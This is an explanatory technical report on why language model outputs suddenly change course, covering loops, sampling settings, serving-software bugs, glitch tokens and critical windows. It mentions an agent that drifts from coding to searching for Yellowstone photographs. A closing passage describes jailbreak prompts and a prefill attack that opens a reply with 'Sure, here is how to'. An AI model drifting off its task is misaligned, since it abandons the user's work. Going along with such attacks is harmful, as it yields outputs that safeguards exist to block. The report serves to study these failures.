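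Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped attention pattern. The models they examined attend mostly to the beginning of the context and to the most recent tokens, so a plot of attention against position is high at both ends. Once the recent tokens are all repeats, most of the attention that isn't on the beginning goes to repeated text, so the next token is likely to continue the repetition. This explanation is compatible with copying by induction heads, although those heads select tokens by what preceded them, while the V-shape depends on position. The explanation also accounts for numerical loops in models that never hesitate, because the decimal expansion of a fraction can be periodic, and correct digits alone can then fill the recent context with repetition. The evidence is again observational, because the researchers did not alter the attention pattern.

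### Do larger models loop less?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether model size affects looping. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the loop rate under greedy decoding fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and scale, though their results for these families at temperature 0.6 show a more specific pattern.

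| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |

Within the R1-Distill-Qwen family, larger models loop less overall, also at temperatures 0.1 and 1. This correlation disappears when different families are pooled, because training matters more than size. For example, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, distilled from a later version of R1, looped far less than the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the earlier version.

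The effect of model size also depends on the type of loop. In Qwen3, statement loops become rarer with size at this temperature while numerical loops become more common, so the total hardly changes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and seldom require long strings of digits, so the tests by Pipis and colleagues would mostly have caught statement loops.

Some of the outputs counted as numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues set their threshold at 500 tokens because, they reasoned, no task needs more than 500 digits. But one of their published examples requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that wrote it using one token per digit would be marked as looping. If larger models complete such tasks more often, their numerical loop rate would rise because they gave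 more correct answers. It is unclear how many of the tasks have this problem.

The studies also differed in their repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Duan and colleagues ran the open models with a penalty of 1.1, and Pipis and colleagues used none. This may partly explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on only 17% of the 2025 AIME problems at temperature 0.1 in the Duan study, but in 49% of greedy responses in the Pipis study. The lower figure is five loops in 30 problems, too few to reveal a trend with model size.

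For statement loops, the evidence suggests that larger models loop less than smaller ones with similar training. It doesn't support predicting a model's loop rate from its size alone.

### What a higher temperature fixes

Developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model solved 73% of a set of mathematics problems at temperature 0.6. With greedy decoding, it solved only 62%, and its responses often looped or hit the length limit.

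The example with a hard choice shows the effects and limits of temperature. Software applies a temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, the student gives a probability of 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of five steps, one of which is correct.

| Temperature | Chance of going back | Chance of the correct step |
|---|---|---|
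| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

A higher temperature breaks the loop because the student no longer goes back every time, but it doesn't help the student identify the correct step. At an extremely high temperature, all six options would be equally likely, so the student would have a one in six chance of choosing the correct step, compared with the teacher's 70%.

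The student therefore escapes loops but takes longer to reach the goal. Pipis and colleagues measured this in a version of the graph puzzle in which the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path. At temperature 1, the network's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The teacher in this version takes the correct path on half of its visits to the root, so it needs two visits on average. A student that gives each path a probability of 0.14 needs about seven. The network reached the goal within the token limit in 72% of puzzles, while the teacher almost always did.

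Raising the temperature works much better when the learning errors are small. In the puzzle where the network only kept favouring the same paths, its walks at temperature 1 were about as long as the teacher's (29.6 steps against 29.9), and it solved about 99% of the puzzles. The open models look more like the hard case, because at high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer chains of thought than their teacher, QwQ-32B.

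Raising the temperature can reduce one kind of loop while increasing another. On LoopBench, when the temperature was raised from 0.1 to 1, statement loops in Phi-4-reasoning fell from 33% to 9%, but numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%.

For two small models that Liquid AI tested, the main advantage of a higher temperature was that it prevented loops. Liquid AI trained the models to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop would begin. Afterwards, both scored best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse as the temperature approached 1, so there was little sign that randomness also helped them reason by letting them explore.

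### Loop rates in models from 2026

Looping remained common in small models released in 2026, particularly before developers trained against it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B looped in 22.9% of greedy responses to Liquid AI's reasoning prompts, and in 1% after Liquid AI trained it further. The rate for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%.

Liquid AI's January 2026 announcement *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a smaller model looped after each stage of training. The rate was 15.7% after the model first learned from reasoning examples and 15.0% after further training on such examples. It fell to 4.3% when the company trained the model to prefer better responses to looping ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, combined with a penalty for repeated phrases, reduced the rate to 0.4%.

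The penalty may have been essential. Pipis and colleagues found that greedy loop rates were about the same for Phi-4-reasoning (43%) and a version that had received some reinforcement learning (45%). But reinforcement learning can teach a model to finish without making it much better at solving problems. In *Beyond Sharpening*, it raised the measured accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. When the researchers forced an answer from every response that reached the length limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points.

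Larger models from 2026 also loop on some tasks. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to list every episode of the TV series *The Wire*, at temperature 0.7. It looped in five of eight runs when it wrote a chain of thought first and in none when it answered directly. When they applied their edits and allowed longer responses, the model spent thousands of tokens in many of the remaining failures correcting and rephrasing a fact it could not recall. The wording kept changing, so a detector that looks for repeated strings can miss this kind of loop.

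## Which flips are faults of decoding or serving software?

Raising the temperature ends many reasoning loops without changing the model, so the way software picks tokens must be part of the cause. A flip can come from a fault in the learned probabilities, in the rule that picks a token from them, or in the software and hardware that compute the probabilities and apply the rule. Bad probabilities call for further training, a bad rule for different settings, and a serving fault for a bug fix.

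### What temperature does to the odds

A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives new probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which gives 0.55 and 0.45 after rescaling.

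These shifts compound over a phrase. Suppose that at each of ten steps the model assigns probability 0.6 to the token that continues a phrase and 0.4 to a single alternative. The model then produces the whole phrase 0.6% of the time at temperature 1, 2.5% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.1, and greedy decoding produces it every time. A low temperature can make a text almost certain even when its probability at temperature 1 is below 1%.

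### Loops, gibberish and nucleus sampling

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how much the rule for picking tokens matters. For each rule, they had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) generate 5,000 continuations of web document openings, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row. They also computed the model's perplexity on each text.

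| Picking rule | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| The same at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% | 12.4 |

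Sampling from all tokens removed the loops but made the text incoherent. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales drifted to a migration of "umidauda", apparently an invented bird. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one token from it, and one strange token makes further ones more likely.

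The proposed remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p and samples only from those. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 and a threshold of 0.9, the software keeps the first three tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as 40, which is too many when only one word fits and too few when hundreds do. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number, keeping fewer tokens when the model is more certain.

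*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens works. A model's final hidden state holds far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the model can't represent every possible probability distribution and gives some probability to tokens that should have none. The paper proves that a suitable cut-off can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in real text.

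Truncation also discards legitimate rare words. This caused a problem in Holtzman and colleagues' own evaluation, which combined human ratings with the probability of each text. Truncated methods give most possible tokens zero probability, so they at first scored nearly zero even though people preferred their output. The researchers had to mix in 10% of the untruncated probabilities to get a usable score.

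Nucleus sampling can also make a loop permanent. With a threshold of 0.95, if self-reinforcement has raised the probability of the loop's next token to 0.95, the nucleus contains only that token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Once every token in the loop has reached the threshold, the model cannot leave the loop, however long sampling continues. Loops are still less likely to start under nucleus sampling than under greedy decoding.

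### What repetition penalties cost

One common version of the repetition penalty divides a repeated token's positive score by a fixed number such as 1.1. A score of 10 falls to 9.1, which reduces the token's odds against an unpenalised token to about 40% of their former value. A score of 20 falls to 18.2, which reduces those odds to about 16%. Adding 10 to every score would not change the model's probabilities before the penalty, so the penalty's strength depends partly on an arbitrary offset.

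Another version subtracts a fixed amount from a word's score for every earlier appearance. At 0.5 per appearance, a word that has occurred 20 times loses 10 points, and its odds fall by a factor of about 22,000. This would soon break most loops, but it would also suppress text that may have to repeat, such as the word "the", variable names in code, and the digits of a decimal expansion. A strong enough penalty can itself push a long answer from sensible prose into a string of rare words.

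### What "purely a decoding artefact" would mean

If a flip goes away under other decoding settings, that shows only that it needed the old settings, not that it was purely a decoding artefact. A flip is purely a decoding artefact only if the correctly computed probabilities favour normal text at every step, including after the flip began, and only the rule for picking tokens keeps producing abnormal ones. Correcting that rule would then restore normal behaviour immediately, even with the abnormal text still in the context.

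Greedy loops fail this test. Greedy decoding leads the model into the loop, but the learned probabilities keep it there because repetition reinforces itself. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) also argues that a decoding strategy alone doesn't solve the modelling problem. An unlucky draw from the tail usually fails the test too. If the model carries on in the style of the strange token, the text after that token comes from the model's own probabilities.

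### When serving software produces the wrong text

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical answers. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind*, one reply contained the words "glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth" and later repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the fault to an optimisation released that day. The inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. The status page reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

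In the transcript alone, the endless "Happy listening!" looks like an ordinary repetition loop. The faulty kernels may have produced every repeat, or only the first few, after which the repetition reinforced itself. It is unclear from OpenAI's short account which happened, or whether the wrong results affected the token probabilities or only the choice among them.

Anthropic has given much more detail about a later case. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September.

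The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to return to it. A user would have seen answers get worse at one turn and stay worse, as in a flip, but because of the routing rather than the model or the text.

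The second bug was a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected token selection. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, 0.4005 and 0.4010 round to the same number, so two steps of the program could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely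 wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together) and model configurations.

Dropping the top token does the most damage when the model is nearly certain. If the right token has a probability of 98% and the runner-up 1%, removing the right token raises the runner-up's probability to 50%. This incident comes closest of those here to a fault of decoding alone, because the model's own probabilities were sound.

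The problem was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools changed the behaviour. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed it partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This is some evidence that one corrupted token usually doesn't flip a capable model.

### Reports from 2026

Similar faults continued in 2026, and some changed the model's input. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one in the company's programming agent, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its context. On 26 March the company released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users reported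 forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and found that its inference layer had worked correctly throughout, so the error was in the context the model received, not in the probabilities computed from it.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, found a less visible version of the same problem in its GLM-5 models. Under heavy load, programming agents produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters, and engineers could not reproduce this in standard tests. The summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* attributes the problem to timing errors in the serving software, which caches attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. The software could reuse part of this cache too early or read it before the data had arrived, so the model was in effect processing something other than the text in the transcript.

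Zhipu distinguished garbled output from repetition using speculative decoding, in which a fast process guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts the guesses that fit its own predictions. The model accepted very few guesses when the output was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive. Zhipu's software now stops a response if the model accepts fewer than 1.4 tokens at a time in an output longer than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%.

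No comparable account exists for xAI's chatbot Grok, which gave some users incoherent text in August 2026. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* quotes a reply to a request for a PDF that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". The only explanation the article quotes is from Grok's official account, which called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch". The text resembles ChatGPT's output in 2024, which suggests a serving fault, but a very high temperature or a badly set penalty could produce similar text.

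### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens can make output look corrupted even when the software has computed and picked every token correctly. They are entries in a model's vocabulary that make it respond as if the user had written something else. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) collected 7,895 of them from ten models. The usual explanation is that these strings were rare in the training text, so the model never learned useful vectors for them.

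*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the token "fortawesome". When a user wrote "fort awesome" with a space, the model described a library of icons, but without the space it described a game about building forts. To find such tokens, the researchers asked models to repeat each entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Under greedy decoding, 17.17% of entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one test. These rates probably overstate the share of seriously broken tokens, since language models often miscount letters even in ordinary words.

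Text that triggers a glitch can work when the software splits it into different tokens. Tang and colleagues tried to replace each glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same string. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens without changing the weights or the picking rule. A cruder repair, which stopped the software from building the glitch tokens, damaged normal words. For example, blocking "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then failed the tests on that word.

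*GlitchProber* (2024) found that glitch tokens produced abnormal attention patterns and abnormal activity in the small networks within each layer. Adjusting that activity fixed the model's handling of some of these tokens. The fault therefore lies in what the network has learned about particular tokens, and changing the temperature or server would not remove it.

### Why repeating one word can break down

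When a user asks a model to repeat one word over and over, some models comply for a while and then switch to unrelated text. In one example from LLaMA-1, a run of the word "poem" was followed by a passage about industrialisation in the nineteenth-century United States, which then began to repeat. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this behaviour to a specific mechanism in the network, although it looks like a sampling accident.

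The mechanism involves attention sinks. An attention head's weights over the tokens in the context always add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Much of that weight goes to the first token. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the one they are processing, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which leaves a distinctive mark on its vector. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by adding very large values to the hidden state, and later layers then give the first token a large share of their attention.

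A long run of one word produces nearly the same internal signal as a first token. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the average of a thousand identical vectors is that vector. Only the text before the run changes the average, and if ten tokens precede 1,000 copies and attention is spread evenly, those ten contribute about 1% of it. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the last copy's representation becomes indistinguishable from that of the word standing alone. The neurons that mark the first token then mark the copies too, so the copies attract far too much attention and the output diverges.

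The effect appeared after about 450 copies in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Self-reinforcement alone would make the repetition increasingly certain. Copying may have the stronger influence for the first few hundred copies, and the sink neurons later. Chen and Wang's measurements of self-reinforcement stopped at 200 copies, too few for the effect to appear in any of these four models.

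Disabling the neurons removed most of the excess size of the hidden states. Holding them at their normal value stopped the breakdown in the examples Yona and colleagues show, and changed scores on five standard tests by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. This is good causal evidence, but the explanation is incomplete. Some words, such as "dust", didn't create sinks in LLaMA-2, and the way its first layer detects the first token did not carry over to the other models.

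### Finding the fault by replaying the context

An investigator can often locate a fault by rerunning the same context with one thing changed. The replay has to use the tokens the model actually received. In the Claude Code case, the model would have behaved normally in a replay that restored all the earlier reasoning, and the bug would have stayed hidden.

A single replay is weak evidence, because runs of the same prompt can end differently even when nothing has been changed. If a context leads to a flip in 10% of runs, there is about a 12% chance that 20 replays will all show no flip, and it takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. Changing the random seed has no effect under greedy decoding, where some flips still occur.

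Anyone with access to the weights can check more directly by running the original output through a trusted implementation and computing each token's probability. A series of tokens with near-zero probability points to a serving fault. If the tokens were probable, the flip came from the learned probabilities.

| Change in the replay | If the flip disappears | If the flip recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Another random seed | A particular draw, or an intermittent serving fault, probably started it | It doesn't depend on one unlucky draw |
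| Another temperature, threshold or penalty | The flip needed the old picking rule, though the model may still sustain it | The learned probabilities favour it under both rules, or the serving software is at fault |
| Another serving stack with the same weights and settings | The original software or hardware is the likely cause | The cause is in the model, the rule or the context, unless both stacks share a bug |
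| Another model | The cause is specific to the first model's weights, vocabulary or serving software | The context itself probably invites the flip |
| The suspect span removed, or split into different tokens | That span, or its tokenisation, triggers or sustains the flip | The cause lies elsewhere |
| The flipped text kept, with a corrected rule or stack from that point on | The flip was purely an artefact of decoding or serving | The learned probabilities now sustain it, whatever started it |

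## Why can a few tokens turn a whole answer?

Even when the serving software works correctly, one randomly drawn token can determine the rest of an answer. An agent is unlikely to type "Yellowstone" into a search box while coding, but once it has, it will probably look at the results next. In *Blink of an eye*, Li and colleagues explain such sudden changes by treating a model's output as a mixture of different kinds of answer. As the model generates text, the mixture narrows to one kind, and most of the narrowing can happen within a few tokens, called the critical window.

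### How one token changes the odds

In a mixture, each kind of answer has a weight (its overall share of the outputs) and its own probability for every text. The model doesn't have to choose a kind in advance. Each token it writes makes some kinds more probable and others less so. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two kinds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the token's probabilities under them.

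Suppose an agent keeps working in 99% of its runs and wanders off in 1%. At some point it could write a token that has a probability of 20% in runs that wander off and 0.1% in runs that don't, a ratio of 200 to 1. If the agent writes that token, the odds of wandering off go from 1:99 to 200:99, which is a probability of about 67%. If each of the next four tokens is three times as likely in runs that wander off, the probability climbs to 86%, 95%, 98% and 99%. To return to work, the agent would then have to write tokens that are much more likely in runs that keep working, and it has become very unlikely to write them.

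The agent writes the first token in only about 0.3% of runs (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001). A third of those runs belong to the common kind, and later tokens bring the probability of wandering off back towards zero. In the other two-thirds, later tokens confirm the change. A run can therefore settle into a new course after an improbable token, even though the model's weights and its rule for picking tokens stay the same.

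### Cutting an answer and resampling it

Li and colleagues locate the turn with a forward-reverse experiment. They take a finished output that has some property, such as a story about a cat, delete its last tokens and have the model write a new ending. They repeat this many times and count how often the property survives. After a short cut, the word "cat" is still in the text and the new story is nearly always about a cat. Once the cut reaches back before the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog. The critical window is the stretch between these two cuts. (The theory also covers image generators that work by removing noise. There the experiment adds noise to a finished picture instead of cutting text.)

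The main theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, cat stories are a narrow group within the broader group of pet stories. Suppose the cut removes enough text that the remaining beginnings of cat stories look almost like those of pet stories in general (a distance of at most ε). Suppose it also leaves enough text that the beginnings of pet stories hardly overlap with those of all other outputs (a distance of at least 1 − ε²). Resampling the cat stories then gives roughly the model's usual mix of pet stories, with a distance from that mix of at most ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the weight of all other outputs divided by the weight of pet stories.

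This guarantee is weakest for rare kinds. If the broader group makes up at least half of all outputs, the limit is about 1.7ε. If it makes up 1%, W is 99 and the limit is about 71ε, so an ε of 0.01 still allows a distance of 0.71. This follows from Bayes' rule, because when everything else is 99 times more common, even a small chance that it would produce the same beginning matters a lot.

Li and colleagues show that the window is short in several simple models, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In one model, a strong problem solver steps towards the answer with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell them apart grows in proportion to 1/Δ², however long the solution is. The model therefore commits abruptly when two kinds differ sharply at a few tokens. If they differ only slightly at many tokens, the evidence builds up slowly,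 and in a chat this can take many turns.

### Critical windows and wrong answers

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew in advance where the windows should be. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct filled in five blanks, with choices such as pirate or ninja and dog or cat. In 10,000 resampled outputs, the probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the model had written each choice. This was an easy test because each choice was visible in the text.

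They then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. For 400 questions from each benchmark, they cut the response at a series of points and resampled the rest 100 times from each. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of the original final answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, critical windows occurred in 42% of Llama's responses, 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen's.

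One problem was to count the quadrilaterals that can be formed by joining four of six points, the corners of a regular pentagon and its centre. The expected answer was 15, the number of ways to choose four points from six. In the critical window, Qwen wrote that the centre must always be one of the four points, which led it to answer 10.

Responses with a critical window were less accurate than those without one for every model on every benchmark. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen on AQuA, a set of mathematical word problems, to 73 points for Llama on the easier of two science tests. On MATH it was 36 to 46 points.

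Much of this association may come from how a window is defined. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, the probability of a correct answer starts at 80% and can't rise by 50 points unless it falls first. When the model answers wrongly, the probability of that answer starts at 20% or less and has to rise to nearly 100% at some point. Wrong answers would therefore contain more windows even if windows had no particular connection to errors.

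Changing the tokens is a better test of whether they matter. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) identifies critical tokens by paraphrasing the question and checking where the model would strongly prefer a different token from the one it wrote. Replacing these tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones, which is causal evidence that particular tokens influence the answer.

### Which tokens fork, and how often

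Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that can change a whole answer. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer with greedy decoding. At every position in it, they substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. They then used a statistical model to test whether the distribution of final answers changed abruptly at any position. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions for most tasks.

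| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematical word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Other mathematical word problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Simple coin-flip puzzles | 0% |

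Some of the forking tokens were names. In one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972, and the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34. The model then wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Almost all continuations from "Mia" ended in the wrong answer, while those from "Robin" had a completely different distribution of answers. In a physics question, the fork was the first digit of an acceleration, where 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. More surprisingly, some forks were opening parentheses before details that the answer didn't need, such as a unit.

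The chance of sampling a low-probability token also adds up over a long answer. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of sampling a whole answer without drawing any token that would substantially shift the distribution of final answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Such a shift doesn't always change the final answer, because later tokens can reverse it.

The method also works for properties other than the final answer. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes using it on a toxic reply to a request for a joke. Continuations are rarely toxic when they begin at the start of the reply and nearly always toxic when they begin near its end, so the turn lies where the probability of a toxic continuation jumps.

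With only 30 samples, noise can look like a fork. If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 samples. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters, and resampled answers to 100 exam questions 200 times for each plausible alternative token. Most of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens disappeared, leaving smooth curves with sharp changes at a few points. The differences between independent sets of samples shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected from sampling noise alone. Real forks are therefore rarer than the early plots suggested. The shares in the table are less affected, because the test behind them looked for lasting shifts, but some of the weaker forks may still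 be noise.

Looking for tokens with high entropy is a way to find candidates that takes less compute. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that, in over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B, more than half had an entropy below 0.01, while the top 20% were above 0.672. High-entropy tokens were typically words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". For an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on just the top 20% of tokens matched training on all of them. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME than training on all tokens. A high-entropy token isn't always a fork, because a model may split its probability between "thus" and "so" when both lead to the same answer.

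### When reasoning models commit

Testing every token in a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. They resampled the response 100 times from each sentence, then compared continuations that followed the original sentence with those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set a plan or backtracked from an earlier step affected the final answer most.

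By contrast, calculations appeared most important when the model was interrupted after each sentence and forced to answer. The two results are compatible because forcing an answer tests what the model can answer at that point, while resampling shows which answer it is likely to reach if it continues. A calculation makes the answer available, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

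*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) used forced answers to study three larger reasoning models, with 14 to 26 billion parameters. In gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that most raised the model's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most influential sentence. On average, the largest rise came 13–23% of the way through the chain of thought in Gemma 4 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer afterwards, but this had little effect on it.

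To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers on one side of it in gpt-oss-20b's responses to AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before. This probably exaggerates the difference, because when the researchers altered the numbers before the boundary, they also removed all the text after it, leaving the model without later reasoning that might have compensated.

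Other results suggest that when a model commits to an answer depends on the task and on how commitment is defined. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that about half of all reasoning tokens come after the forced answer last changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found stable commitment only near the end of written-out arithmetic. Models could often give the correct answer early but then switched to a wrong one during the reasoning, and the study counted a commitment only if every later answer was also correct.

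### What the theory takes for granted

The mixture theory explains how commitment can be abrupt, but not why the rare kind had any probability. In the example, 1% of runs wander off wherever the critical window is, and the tokens only determine which runs do. Li and colleagues call the question of how a model learns its distribution "orthogonal" to their work, so their theory can't explain why Claude gave any noticeable probability to looking at photographs during a coding task.

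The theory also lets researchers choose the kinds of behaviour after seeing what happened. For the Yellowstone episode, Li and colleagues define one kind as coding and the other as searching for Yellowstone, and assume that the two separate when the agent first decides to search. These choices guarantee that the window falls at that decision. To make a real prediction, researchers need kinds they can measure in advance.

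Li and colleagues tried this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. As a stand-in for the harmful kind, they used a version of Llama fine-tuned not to refuse, and they took the ratio of the probabilities that it and the normal model gave to a text. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this ratio caught at most 10% of any type of jailbreak, whereas a classifier that used the model's internal activity caught 66–100%. The result shows that the ratio is hard to use in practice, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the stand-in may have been a poor match for the harmful kind inside the normal model.

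The theory also doesn't explain why a model fails to recover. If the agent looked at photographs for a minute and then returned to its code, that run would count as a third kind, with its own weight. Bigelow and colleagues suggest why this third kind might be rare. A person who says "Billy woke up in a hole" but meant "hotel" will probably correct the word, whereas a language model may continue with a story about a hole. Unlike the person, the model may have had no intention that the word failed to match, and the wrong word is now part of the text it is continuing.

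Models can recover from an isolated mistake, but QwQ-32B's failure to escape its student's long loop suggests that recovery gets harder as more text repeats the mistake. This fits the Bayesian account, in which each further token in the same direction makes recovery less likely.

### Training on corrections

In Li and colleagues' model, a harmful answer becomes hard to leave because safe answers almost never begin in the same way. When they reproduced a known attack that supplies the opening words of a reply, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama jumped after only a few words of "Sure, here is how to". They argue that fine-tuning on replies in which a bad start is followed by a correction can help, because a safe answer could then follow such an opening. They use this to explain why such training had worked in earlier research, but did not do the training themselves.

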